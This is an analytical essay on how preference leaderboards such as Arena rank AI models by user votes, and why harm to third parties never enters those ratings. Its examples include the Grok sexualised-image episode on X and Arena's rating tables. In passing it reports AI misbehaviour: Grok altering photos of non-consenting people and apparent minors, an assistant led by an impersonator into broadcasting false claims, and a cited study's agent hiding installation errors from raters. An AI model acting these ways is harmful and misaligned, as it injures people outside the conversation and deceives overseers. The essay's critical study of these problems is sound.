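# Why votes on AI answers cannot register harm to third parties

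## What does a vote on a preference leaderboard record?

A preference leaderboard ranks AI models by people's choices between pairs of answers. Most of the models are large language models, which write text in reply to a typed request, or prompt. The best-known preference leaderboard is Arena, a free public website where a visitor puts a question to two models at once and picks the better reply. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and two other universities opened the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. The project later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. When it announced the change, Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and 60 million conversations a month. Many of those conversations involve no vote, since the site also lets people chat with a single model.

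In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) objected that most benchmarks consist of fixed questions with known answers. Such questions can leak into a model's training data and look little like the open-ended ones people ask in practice, and for many complex tasks nobody can establish the right answer. They founded a leaderboard where people ask their own questions, and they rank the models by which answers the askers choose.

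LMArena told its voters that their preferences had already changed how companies train models and which ones they release. According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies also put unreleased models on the site under codenames so that votes can influence which versions move forward.

### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Suppose a tenant wants help with a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. The site sets no questions, so she types the request in her own words. Two answers appear side by side, without the names of the models that wrote them. Arena's *How It Works* tells her to "decide which answer best fits your needs", while its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) invites her to vote for the response she prefers. If she cannot decide, she may send the same two models more messages before voting. The version that Chiang and colleagues described also had "tie"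 and "both are bad" buttons for undecided voters.

The site reveals which models the voter was reading only after she has voted. It then draws a new pair, and if she continues the conversation, both new models receive the winning answer as part of the conversation history. Most people stop early. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* examined votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 70% were the first of their session, though one session ran to 118 votes.

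Arena counts a vote in its public ranking only if the models were anonymous when it was cast. It excludes votes from a separate mode in which visitors choose two named models to compare, votes cast after the names have appeared, and conversations in which a model gives away its identity. It also drops the votes of users whose choices look statistically arbitrary. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has turned a tenth of its one-to-one chats into battles since March 2026 and has counted the resulting votes since May. People in these chats may skip the vote, and Arena discards the skipped cases, so every remaining vote is a choice of A or B.

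The voter is the person who wrote the prompt. Arena's video rankings used to include votes from a wider community on Discord, a chat service, where members could judge clips that someone else had requested. Since March 2026, only the author of the prompt may vote. The Discord members had no particular stake in the clips, so the change did not exclude anyone the clips had harmed.

### From votes to a rating

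A pile of wins and losses is not yet a ranking, because models meet different opponents, and a model that mostly faced weak ones would look better than it is. Arena deals with this by means of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assigns every AI model a single number for its strength, the rating, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings. On the scale familiar from chess, where A has rating a and B has rating b, the formula is:

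P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

If one model is rated 1100 and another 1000, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56. One divided by 1.56 is about 0.64, so voters should prefer the higher-rated model in about 64 battles out of 100. Equal ratings give 50%, and a gap of 400 points gives about 91%. Scaling by 400 puts the ratings in the same range as chess ratings without changing any prediction. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call this rescaling "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

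Rating gaps on the real leaderboard are often smaller than 100 points. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces the public software package behind the rankings, includes a sample top ten from the 2025 votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 1124 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is tenth with 1061. By the formula, Gemini 2.5 Flash would win about four in ten battles against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The software chooses the ratings that make the wins and losses from the votes most probable. Each rating has a margin of error, which shrinks as votes accumulate. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it appears on the public board.

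The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 200 points to every model would leave every prediction the same. The operators therefore have to fix the scale themselves; for its comparisons over time, LMArena held one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at exactly 1114. A rating of 1124 has meaning only relative to other ratings. It shows that voters tended to like a model's answers better than the answers they saw next to them, not that the answers were good. The "both are bad" button lets a voter reject both answers, but it did little to change this. In the older rating code, which a user pasted into an online discussion, *Human level representation?*, "both are bad" earned each model half a win, the same as a tie.

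Arena corrects its calculation for some influences on voters that it regards as distortions. It can adjust for style, such as an answer's length and formatting. In the battles it inserts into one-to-one chats, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the chat. It added a term to the formula for each effect. All three corrections concern how the answers looked to the voter or what she had read beforehand.

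### What the record leaves out

A drawing that Chiang and colleagues showed at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 illustrates how much a vote leaves out. A person asks a question, reads two answers and clicks "B is better". For the conference audience, Chiang and colleagues captioned the first answer as misinterpreting the question and the second as correct and well organised, but the site receives only the click.

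LMArena released 140,000 conversations with its 2025 study and listed the key fields that come with each vote. They include identifiers for the vote and the session, the vote's position within the session, the full text of both conversations, and the outcome, which is model A, model B, tie or both bad. The remaining fields hold counts of length and formatting, labels for the kind of prompt, and a mark for whether it involves code. LMArena's basic example of how to compute a leaderboard loads only three of the columns: the names of the two models and the winner.

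The leaderboard records the tenant's choice but not her reason for it. She may have chosen B because it got the law right, was shorter, or sounded angrier, and the entry would be the same in each case.

The vote also doesn't record how strongly she prefers the answer. A 64% win rate could result whether voters barely cared which answer they got or most of them cared a great deal. Chiang and colleagues asked for a comparison instead of a score because they thought it hard to hold many different people to one grading standard, although they noted that their method could accommodate degrees of preference. In an in-house arena at the chipmaker NVIDIA, annotators do record degrees of preference, choosing among five options that run from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B.

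The vote also doesn't record what happened afterwards. The tenant votes after reading the two letters and before sending either, and the site does not follow up a month later to check whether the boiler works. The data also leaves out the landlord's view of the letter, and no question on the voting screen concerns anyone but the voter.

Arena may hold more data than it publishes. The text of the conversations also survives, so a researcher could read the tenant's prompt and work out that a landlord was involved. But the researcher would have to add that judgement later, because it isn't part of the vote, and ratings are ordinarily calculated without it.

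### What the operators say they measure

The people who run the site have described what it measures in several ways. On the same conference display in 2024, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" for language models. The human in that phrase is the person who typed the question. Their paper refers to alignment with human preferences and reports that the crowd's votes agree well with those of expert raters. That agreement is evidence that voters judge the answers in front of them well, but it doesn't show how those answers affect people who never saw them.

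Arena's 2026 descriptions of what the same votes measure range from modest to ambitious. In a guide to reading the rankings, Arena (2026) explains that each board orders models by how often voters prefer them in battles, which is close to a literal account of the arithmetic, apart from the adjustment for opponents. In its FAQ, it describes the leaderboards as grounded in "community judgment", and in the announcement of its new name, it presents interactions on the site as "signals of real-world utility". Satisfaction, judgment and utility differ. A person can be satisfied with an answer that turns out to be useless, and a community can judge a thing harmful even though each of its members enjoys using it.

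Arena no longer relies on votes alone. In June 2026 it opened a separate ranking for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks as well as write replies. Arena builds that ranking without pairwise votes, from signals such as whether the user approved the result, whether she praised or complained, and whether the agent tried to use a tool that does not exist. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) also lists a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account, added in July, and an Alignment Index, added in October, which tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and agents that deceptively present a task as complete. These additions supplement the preference leaderboard and do not change what a vote means.

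### Who counts as a third party

In any one battle, a third party is anyone affected by an answer who neither wrote the prompt nor votes. Someone who votes on Arena every day is therefore still a third party to the tenant's battle if her letter affects him. Third parties can also benefit. If the landlord replaces the boiler, neighbours on the same heating system get warm rooms because of a letter they never read.

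Third parties differ in how visible they are to the voter. The tenant knows who the landlord is, can guess how he will react to the letter, and could choose to consider his interests when she compares the drafts.

An unidentified victim is a particular person whose identity nobody yet knows. When a man selling a used car asks for an advertisement that glosses over the faulty brakes, one buyer will bear the consequences, but at the time of the vote all anyone knows about that buyer is that they will answer the advertisement.

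Harm may also be spread so thinly across the public that each person loses little. If thousands of shopkeepers ask an AI to invent customer reviews, everyone who reads reviews can trust them a little less. A shopkeeper who votes on such an answer bears part of that loss too, but her part is tiny compared with what the reviews are worth to her shop.

If a vote on a preference leaderboard records only the voter's own satisfaction, harm to third parties never affects the rating. A model could then rank first even though its answers do more harm to others than those of the models it beat.

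## How can an answer that pleases the user harm someone else?

People often ask AI models for answers that will go to someone else or are about someone else, like the tenant's letter to her landlord. The request affects both how the answer can harm that person and how likely the voter is to notice the harm before she votes.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed the research on people who become involved with another person's AI assistant. They start from what they call the single-user assumption, under which developers build an assistant around one person's goals, history and permissions. The standard chat format also has only one role for humans, labelled "user". Three of the researchers screened 3,470 records published between January 2022 and September 2026. They ended with 58 studies, including ten from supplementary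 searches, from which they drew 118 "risk instances". In each instance, an assistant organised around one user came to involve at least one other person, and a reader can trace how a risk followed.

Chen and colleagues define a non-user as someone who does not operate the assistant but becomes involved through information about them, through microphones or cameras in a shared space, or through exposure to what the assistant writes or does. Third parties to an Arena battle are a wider group, because they include people who receive messages through an assistant, whom Chen and colleagues count as directly involved. The study assigned 123 roles to the people in its 118 instances. Of these, 41 were recipients and others who dealt with the user through the assistant, 8 were people whose information the assistant handled, and 15 were people whom its sensors picked up or its outputs reached. The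 people in these 64 roles, about half the total, would have no vote if the user were comparing answers on Arena. The other 59 roles belonged to people who shared an assistant, or the systems behind it, with the user.

In 94 of the 118 instances, the evidence came from the study itself, such as interviews, benchmarks or experiments. In the other 24, the researchers only argued that the risk exists. Chen and colleagues warn that their counts show what researchers have written about, not how often or how badly people are harmed. Thirty of the 58 studies were preprints. The review is good evidence that these harms can happen, but weak evidence of how common any of them is.

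### Words meant for someone else

Suppose a diner asks an AI to write a complaint to a restaurant and names the waiter. One draft mentions cold soup and a long wait. The other adds that the waiter was contemptuous, which the diner had not quite said, and he votes for that draft because it is stronger. The manager then cuts the waiter's shifts. The diner could have foreseen something like this, since he gave the waiter's name. But he voted before sending the complaint, so he could not know whether the manager would believe it.

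An employer who wants to be rid of a careless bookkeeper asks an AI for a warm reference. The reference harms whoever hires her next, someone nobody can name yet, like the buyer of the used car. The employer can guess the harm her mistakes will do. The sender of a deceptive message, such as one that appears to come from the recipient's bank, knows exactly what harm he intends. He prefers the more convincing of two drafts, and that draft does more damage.

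In these cases the user still has to send the text and may decide not to, but some assistants now send messages themselves. Chen and colleagues report that assistants sharing information on a user's behalf disclosed more personal detail than the recipient needed. They also cite *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which describes how an impersonator got an assistant to broadcast false claims about another person. That person had no part in the exchange, and the assistant's user had not asked for the broadcast.

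### Advice on a quarrel heard from one side

A man writes that his sister leaves him to look after their mother alone, and asks whether he should stop speaking to her. One answer tells him he has been patient long enough, and the other asks what he knows about his sister's circumstances. If he votes for the first answer and acts on it, his sister loses contact with him because of a conversation she never saw.

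The model has only the brother's account to go on. *TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that users routinely tell assistants things the assistants cannot independently check. Its experiments address a different question, how to make a model more or less trusting by altering its internal activity, but it cites earlier work in which models failed to challenge questionable assumptions. Even a model that challenges every weak assumption can give advice that is sound on the facts the brother gave but unfair to the sister because of a fact he left out, such as her own illness.

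The brother knows that his sister would lose out, just as the tenant knew that the landlord would, but he may not see that she would be wronged. To see that, he would have to doubt the version of events he brought to the site while deciding which answer suits him better. Researchers have run experiments on how people respond to this sort of advice.

Such a conversation can also reach the other party more directly. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in a study covered by Chen and colleagues, looked at people who share an account with an AI assistant. They could read each other's histories, and private prompts about a disagreement were later used in a confrontation between the people involved. Here the harm came from the prompt, which would have stayed in the history with either answer.

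### Pictures and personal information

When a user asks for an altered picture of a real person, the third party is the person pictured. Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a former colleague and asks for a version in which she appears drunk at her desk. He gets two pictures and votes for the more realistic one. Many similar requests are harmless, such as altering a photograph of oneself or making a birthday card for a friend who will enjoy it. The voter is well placed to tell these cases apart because he knows who is in the photograph and whether she agreed, but he cannot know how far the picture will spread once he shares it.

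Harm is harder to notice when an answer infers personal information. A manager pastes a month of an employee's emails into the prompt and asks why she has seemed distracted. One answer says she is probably pregnant, based on the times of her appointments, and the other declines to guess. The manager finds the first more useful. Because nothing has left the conversation, he may not realize that the answer has affected her, but he now has a guess about her health that did not come from her. He has no easy way to find out if the guess is wrong, and if he passes her over for promotion because of it, she is unlikely to learn why.

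The largest group in the review, 52 of the 118 instances, consists of breaches of the boundary between one person's information and another's, and 36 of these are empirical. Many concern users who can see each other's data. Others concern non-users, including work on assistants with access to someone's messages, emails, calendars and documents. These assistants could combine items that may be innocuous on their own to make sensitive inferences about people in the owner's circle. Meeting recorders and wearable devices also capture the voices and faces of people nearby. Some researchers have built remedies, such as filters that keep bystanders' speech from reaching the model. Across all 118 instances, Chen and colleagues found an implemented or tested response in 32, only a proposal in 70, and no response in 16.

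### Losses spread over many people

A jobseeker asks an AI for eighty cover letters, one for each vacancy on a list, each claiming a long-standing interest in the firm. The letters are good, and he votes for them. His letters alone harm nobody in particular, but if most applicants do the same, recruiters stop learning anything from cover letters, and an applicant who really has followed a firm for years loses a way to show it.

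The voter could hardly see this harm even if he compared the two answers more closely, because it depends on what thousands of other applicants do. It is also hard to say that he does wrong, since he would be at a disadvantage if he wrote his letters by hand while everyone else used a model.

Chen and colleagues exclude such losses because their method requires a traceable link between an assistant, another person and a risk, and these losses cannot be traced to any one person. Their figures therefore cannot be used to compare the size of diffuse harm with that of harm to identifiable people.

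### The pictures Grok made

In December 2025 and January 2026, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, which several groups counted independently. xAI also owns the social network X, where users can ask Grok's public account to alter a picture, and it posts the result for everyone to see. According to Fortune (2026), the problem began after xAI launched Grok Imagine, its picture and video generator, in 2025. It grew in late December, when Grok apparently started to grant large numbers of requests to modify images that other people had posted.

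*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *The New York Times*, 2026) reports that interest in Grok's images surged on 31 December, when Musk shared one it had made of him in a bikini. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs or to put them in sexual poses. From 31 December to 8 January, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

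The first estimate came from the non-profit AI Forensics. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, and 50,000 posts that mentioned its account. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people presented as women. In 2% of the images, someone appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini vision model to estimate age (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026).

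Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, one to find pictures of women and one to decide whether a picture was sexual. They then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts most likely contained sexualised imagery of women, which comes to about 1.8 million across the nine days. They called this figure conservative.

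The highest estimate is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that researches online abuse. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over eleven days from 29 December. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified the images, according to Red Hot Cyber. An image counted as sexualised if someone in it was in a sexual position, wore revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or was covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 (65%) met the definition and that 101 were sexualised images that likely showed children. Scaled up, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children.

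The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million are closer than they look, because the *Times* counted only women and looked for a safe minimum, while the Center counted women, men and children and covered two more days. The figure for children is less certain than the total because it rests on 101 pictures. Even if every classification were right, sampling error would leave a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

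All three estimates depend on software that classifies what a picture shows, and no such software can determine whether the person in it consented. Some users will have altered photographs of themselves. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is an entry in the AI incident database of the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its AI-generated summary describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, which is more than the Center's method could establish. But the complaints leave no doubt that a great many people had not consented. One woman wrote under a sexualised image of herself on 5 January: "I didn't give you my permission."

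For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research on one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, which at its peak in 2023 held 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people. Grok's users needed no forum, because on X the answer to a request was itself a public post. By contrast, the manager's guess stays in his conversation, and the diner has to send his complaint. Whoever asked Grok for a picture could see the person in it, and AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) reports that 83% of those who asked appeared to be male. When a user wanted to humiliate the woman in the picture, the harm to her was part of why the answer pleased him.

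### What stopped it, and how far

On 8 January, X restricted Grok's image generation on its platform to paying users. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, and criticised X for having "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". The following week, X announced that it would no longer let anyone use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

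The restrictions cut the share of sampled images on X that showed people in minimal attire from around half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). They did not cover Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics and the magazine *Wired* found that users could obtain images far more explicit than those on X. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding material that seemed to show minors, which it passed to French regulators.

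Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok, and India ordered X to remove unlawful content and review the technology, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation, the Scottish magazine Holyrood reported. In March, a class action in California alleged that Grok had altered pictures of apparent minors. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described this material and quoted Henry Ajder, who has tracked explicit synthetic media for nearly a decade and thought Grok still fell short of other mainstream tools.

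The counts cover only what Grok's public account posted, so they leave out pictures that people made privately in the app or with other software. In *Sexualized images on X*, a piece for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh argues that the problem of non-consensual AI images on X goes well beyond Grok.

### Where xAI's models stood on Arena

Arena runs separate boards for pictures and video. On 10 February 2026, about four weeks after X tightened its rules, an xAI model was first on the image-to-video board, which ranks models that turn a still picture into a short clip (Arena, 2026). OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), which copied the board, names the model as Grok Imagine Video 720p. Its rating was 1402±9, one point above a Google model at 1401±12. By 6 March the xAI model had 66,616 votes and was still first at 1404±6, with Google's at 1402±12.

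By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of one or two points means that voters would split almost evenly between the two models. Arena's margins of error allowed the xAI model any rank from first to fourth in February and from first to third in March, so it was level with the best. But it also led the voter-based image-to-video ranking of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*.

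The pictures on X were mostly altered still images, so the closer comparison is Arena's image-editing leaderboard, where a voter supplies a picture and an instruction and chooses between two edited versions.

| Date in 2026 | Best xAI model | Its rating | Rating of the top model | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | none among 28 models | – | 1417±8 | LMArena |
| 16 January | none among 31 models | – | 1422±9 | LMArena |
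| February, before the 25th | 5th of 36 | 1330±5 | 1413±4 | OpenEnvision Lab (copy) |
| 25 February | 6th of 38 | 1323±4 | 1407±4 | Arena |
| 2 March | 6th of 39 | 1341±6 | 1406±4 | Arena |
| 26 March | 6th of 39 | 1338±4 | 1398±4 | Arena |
| 22 May | 3rd of 47 | 1388±8 | 1467±5 | Arena |

In the weeks when xAI shared the lead in video, its best image-editing model ranked fifth or sixth of nearly forty, 65 to 84 points behind the leader. At that distance it would win about four in ten battles against the top model. That is a respectable ranking, but it does not support the claim that the public's favourite image editor was the one that had undressed strangers.

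The editing board had no xAI entry in the first half of January, when users were flooding X with the pictures, so Grok's editor had no public rating there that the harm could lower. The xAI models added later may also be newer versions than the one that answered requests on X.

The video model is even less connected to the altered photographs on X, because a different tool altered them, although xAI sells both under the name Grok Imagine. Neither board tests whether a model will make sexualised images of real people, and a rating does not show whether any voter asked for one or how often a model refused. So the ratings are not evidence that xAI's models rose because they were willing to do what others refused.

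The events on X also suggest that much of the harm depended on the rules a company sets for each product. Within a couple of weeks, revealing pictures became much rarer on X, while the app and website kept producing them. An Arena rating applies to a model under Arena's settings, and people may use that model elsewhere under stricter or looser ones.

The people in the pictures could object in public, complain to a regulator or go to court, and some did. If a user had asked Arena to alter a stranger's photograph, the user would have chosen between two altered versions, and the stranger would have had no vote.

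## Why does that harm not reach the rating?

The person in the photograph has no vote, but she could still affect the rating if the user who asked for the picture took her side. Voters can reject an answer because it would hurt someone else. So the argument that ratings leave out harm to third parties has to cover what voters know and care about, as well as who gets to vote. It runs as follows:

1. Arena calculates a model's rating from votes, with corrections for recorded features of the battle such as an answer's length or position.
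2. Only the person who wrote the prompt votes, and she chooses the answer she prefers.
3. Harm to a third party changes her choice only if she expects it and gives it some weight.
4. Some answers harm third parties in ways that the voter does not expect or does not fully weigh.
5. Therefore some harm to third parties has no effect on the rating, and one model can rank above another although its answers do less good overall.

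Arena's rules establish who votes and what goes into the rating. Harm that nobody expects cannot, almost by definition, sway anyone's choice, but it may be correlated with something that does. For example, a company that tests its models carefully may produce answers that are both clearer and safer. Its high rating would then coincide with low harm, even though voters were rewarding only the clarity.

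The dispute is about how much harm voters overlook or discount. The argument holds even if voters are not selfish. If they count harm at half its true size, the rating still leaves out the other half.

### A small model

Let v be the private value of an answer, h the harm it actually does to others, ĥ ("h-hat") the harm the voter perceives, and λ (lambda) the weight she gives that harm compared with her own interests. Her vote depends on the utility

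u = v − λĥ

while the answer's social value is

w = v − h

A benefit to others counts as negative harm. A voter with λ = 0 ignores other people, and one with λ = 1 cares about a stranger's loss as much as her own.

In the case of the diner who complained about a waiter, suppose the sharper draft, with the charge of contempt, is worth £5 more to him than the plain one and costs the waiter £50 in lost shifts. The diner thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the manager will act on it, so he perceives a harm of £10. He gives the waiter's money a fifth of the weight he gives his own, so that harm counts as only £2 to him. He therefore sees the sharper draft as £3 better and votes for it, although it leaves the two men £45 worse off together.

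If v, h and ĥ stand for the differences between two answers, the vote goes to the socially worse answer whenever v is larger than λĥ but smaller than h. When ĥ equals h and λ equals 1, u equals w and this cannot happen. A voter can also imagine a danger that doesn't exist and reject an answer that would have hurt nobody.

The vote leaves out h − λĥ of the harm, which is £48 for the waiter. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same accounting for advertising. In its model, advertisers bid what a slot is worth to them, including any concern they already have for others, and a separate term covers the effects they ignore. Nothing in the bids limits that term, so the highest bidder can win while doing arbitrarily large harm.

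The Bradley–Terry model does not include h either. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the model ties the chance that someone chooses an option to the option's utility for that person. That utility is u, so h can affect the rating only through ĥ and λ.

### Where the harm drops out

The waiter would have picked the plain draft, but he has no vote on Arena. His £50 can therefore affect the rating only if the diner considers it when voting.

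The diner votes before he sends the complaint, so his vote can reflect the harm only if he predicts it. If he knew how often managers act on such complaints, he could work out the likely harm to the waiter and vote accordingly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about people who rate AI systems during training. A rater who knew exactly how a system behaves, and who reasoned perfectly, could judge it correctly without observing anything. The paper calls this case unrealistic.

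Their main concern is raters who see only part of what happened. In one of their examples, an AI agent has to install two pieces of software and can add a command that hides error messages. The rater reads only the log. If she takes a log without errors as a good sign, she prefers the run in which the installation failed and the agent hid it, and training on her choices teaches the agent to hide failures. She cares whether the software works but can't see the outcome. A voter on Arena usually sees even less of what an answer does to a third party, who may be a stranger in another city.

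A voter who knows about the harm still won't lower the rating if they give the harm no weight, as with the sender of the fake bank message. Some users asked Grok for pictures in order to humiliate someone, and for them the weight λ was negative.

A considerate voter may also be unable to express her objection by choosing between two answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that pairwise comparisons give people no way to separate a personal preference from their view of a public good. The jobseeker with eighty cover letters might believe that everybody would be better off under a rule that applicants write their own, but he can only choose between two letters. Flanigan and Si (2026) show in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that comparisons of single cases may fail to capture priorities such as equal treatment, because what these priorities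 require in one case can depend on what happens in others.

Finally, because a vote doesn't record how strong the preference is, the diner's vote against the sharper complaint would count the same whether the complaint would lead to the waiter losing his job or only a few shifts.

### A thousand battles

Suppose that models A and B meet in 1,000 battles, and ignore ties. In 20 of them, fulfilling the request would harm someone. A fulfils all 20 requests and B declines them, and voters side with A in 19 of those battles. The two models are equally good on the other 980, so each wins half.

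| Requests | Battles | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980 | 490 | 490 |
| Harmful if fulfilled | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 509 | 491 |

B, which differs from A only in that it harmed nobody, wins 49.1% of the battles. By the Bradley–Terry formula, its rating is 400 × log₁₀(509/491), or about 6 points, below A's.

The assumption about the 20 voters is plausible. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 Arena votes, in which the win rate fell from 36% to 8% when an answer refused on ethical grounds. Kireyev notes that the analysis makes no causal adjustment, so the kind of prompt that draws a refusal may explain part of the drop.

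The six-point gap is within the margin of error, which is more than 20 points either way after 1,000 battles. It would take about 12,000 battles between the two models to distinguish the gap from chance. By then A would have fulfilled about 240 harmful requests, and the extra votes would have made it more certain that A ranks above B.

Rare harms have little effect on a win rate even when voters judge them correctly. If all 20 voters who saw a harmful answer from A chose B, B would win 510 of the 1,000 battles and lead by about 7 points, whether the harm was a spoiled evening or a death. A could make up for this by being slightly more pleasant in the other battles. If it won 52% of those, it would win about 510 overall and rank first again, despite losing all 20 battles in which it gave a harmful answer.

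### Two worlds with the same votes

The same 1,000 battles, with the same requests, answers and votes, could have different consequences afterwards. In one case, every request that A fulfilled leads to harm. The manager cuts the waiter's shifts, and someone buys the car with the faulty brakes. In the other case, no one is harmed, because the manager throws the complaint away and no one buys the car. Arena's record is the same whether there are 20 victims or none, so every calculation on that record gives the same result, including A's 6-point lead over B.

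More votes would not separate the two worlds, since the new voters could not see what followed either. A better calculation also would not separate them. LMArena built a reweighting feature into its ranking software so that models with few battles get fair treatment, but corrections of this kind change only how much each vote counts, and the votes are the same in both worlds.

A researcher who read the conversations could estimate how likely each of the 20 requests was to hurt somebody, and that estimate would count against A. But it would be the same in both worlds, because the text is the same.

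The two-worlds argument assumes that what happens after one vote doesn't influence later ones. If newspapers reported that waiters had lost work over complaints written by AI, some voters might begin to reject the sharper drafts, and the harm would then reach the rating through ĥ. Voters still couldn't turn against the model responsible, because Arena hides models' names until they have voted. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) counts this as an advantage, since nobody can judge a model by its reputation, but hiding the names also keeps a model's record of harm out of the vote.

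The votes don't even show how much weight voters gave to the harm they did perceive. The diner valued the sharper draft £5 more than the other, then deducted £2 for the harm to the waiter, which left a preference of £3. A diner who valued it only £3 more and never thought of the waiter would have voted the same way.

*Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) distinguishes statistical problems, which arise from small samples and shrink with more data of the same kind, from identification problems, which would remain even with a sample of unlimited size. To solve an identification problem, researchers need new knowledge of the population or data on different features of it. Manski adds that data may partly identify a quantity by confining it to a range. Votes alone do not confine h even to a range, because 20 harms of any size would fit the same record.

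Lang and colleagues prove that when raters see only part of what an agent does, some features of the outcome can leave no trace in their comparisons. This holds even with unlimited comparisons and a learning system that knows exactly what raters believe when they read each log. For example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off the error messages, so the comparisons cannot show how much raters would mind that. In four small simulations, a learner that knew the raters' beliefs found the best behaviour three times, once by what Lang and colleagues consider luck. In the fourth, it kept hiding errors.

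### Why this is not noise or a skewed sample

Careless voting also distorts rankings. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) used 55,000 Arena votes to examine the effect of voters who click without caring. When apathetic votes made up 10% of the data, two of three models moved by five places. But an operator can look for people who vote at random and discard their votes, as Arena does. It can also report the remaining uncertainty. Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each score, which is the range between the best and worst rank that the margins of error allow. The spread covers chance in the votes, so it would be equally wide in both worlds.

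Arena's voters may also differ from the general public. If programmers were over-represented, for example, and the site knew who they were, it could give their votes less weight. Arena tells visitors that more votes make the leaderboard more "reliable and representative", which is reasonable as a claim about whose preferences it covers.

Wider participation wouldn't bring in third parties, though. If everyone on Earth voted on Arena, the waiter would vote on answers to his own prompts, and the diner would still be the only person to vote on the complaint. Reweighting wouldn't help either, because it works only when some people in the sample can stand in for those who are missing. In Arena's one-to-one battles, only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the answers, so there are no third-party votes to weight more heavily.

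### When only some voters weigh the harm

Real voters differ in how much they care about strangers, and Arena pools their votes without recording these differences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this situation. It uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is absent from the data that a ranking or scoring system learns from, such as a rater's income, her mood or the question she thought she was answering. In the model above, λ and ĥ are hidden context.

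They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count, an old voting rule that, in their version, scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the other options. They were writing about training AI models, where the options are answers, whereas on a leaderboard the options are the models. The proof assumes that every pair of options is equally likely to be compared. Arena changes its pairing as models come and go, so its ranking matches the Borda order only approximately.

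In an example from their proofs, the rule does not pick the option with the highest average value. Six voters in ten value option X at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Nine in ten value Y at 3, and the rest at 1. Everyone values Z at 2. X averages 6 against 2.8 for Y, and beats each rival in 60% of comparisons. Y beats X in only 40% of comparisons but Z in 90%, so it wins 65% overall and comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of Borda counts, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head.

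The rating therefore depends on how many voters object to harm to third parties, not on how severe the harm is. If 30% of voters weigh harm fully and the rest ignore it, model A wins 14 of the 20 harmful requests, model B wins 6, and A leads by about 3 points. If half the voters objected, the two models would tie. B would gain from declining only if a majority objected.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if hidden differences scatter people's valuations of every option in the same random way, pooled comparisons still rank the options by average utility. Concern for third parties doesn't meet that condition because it matters only in battles where an answer would hurt someone, so it counts against models that fulfil requests for such answers but not against those that decline.

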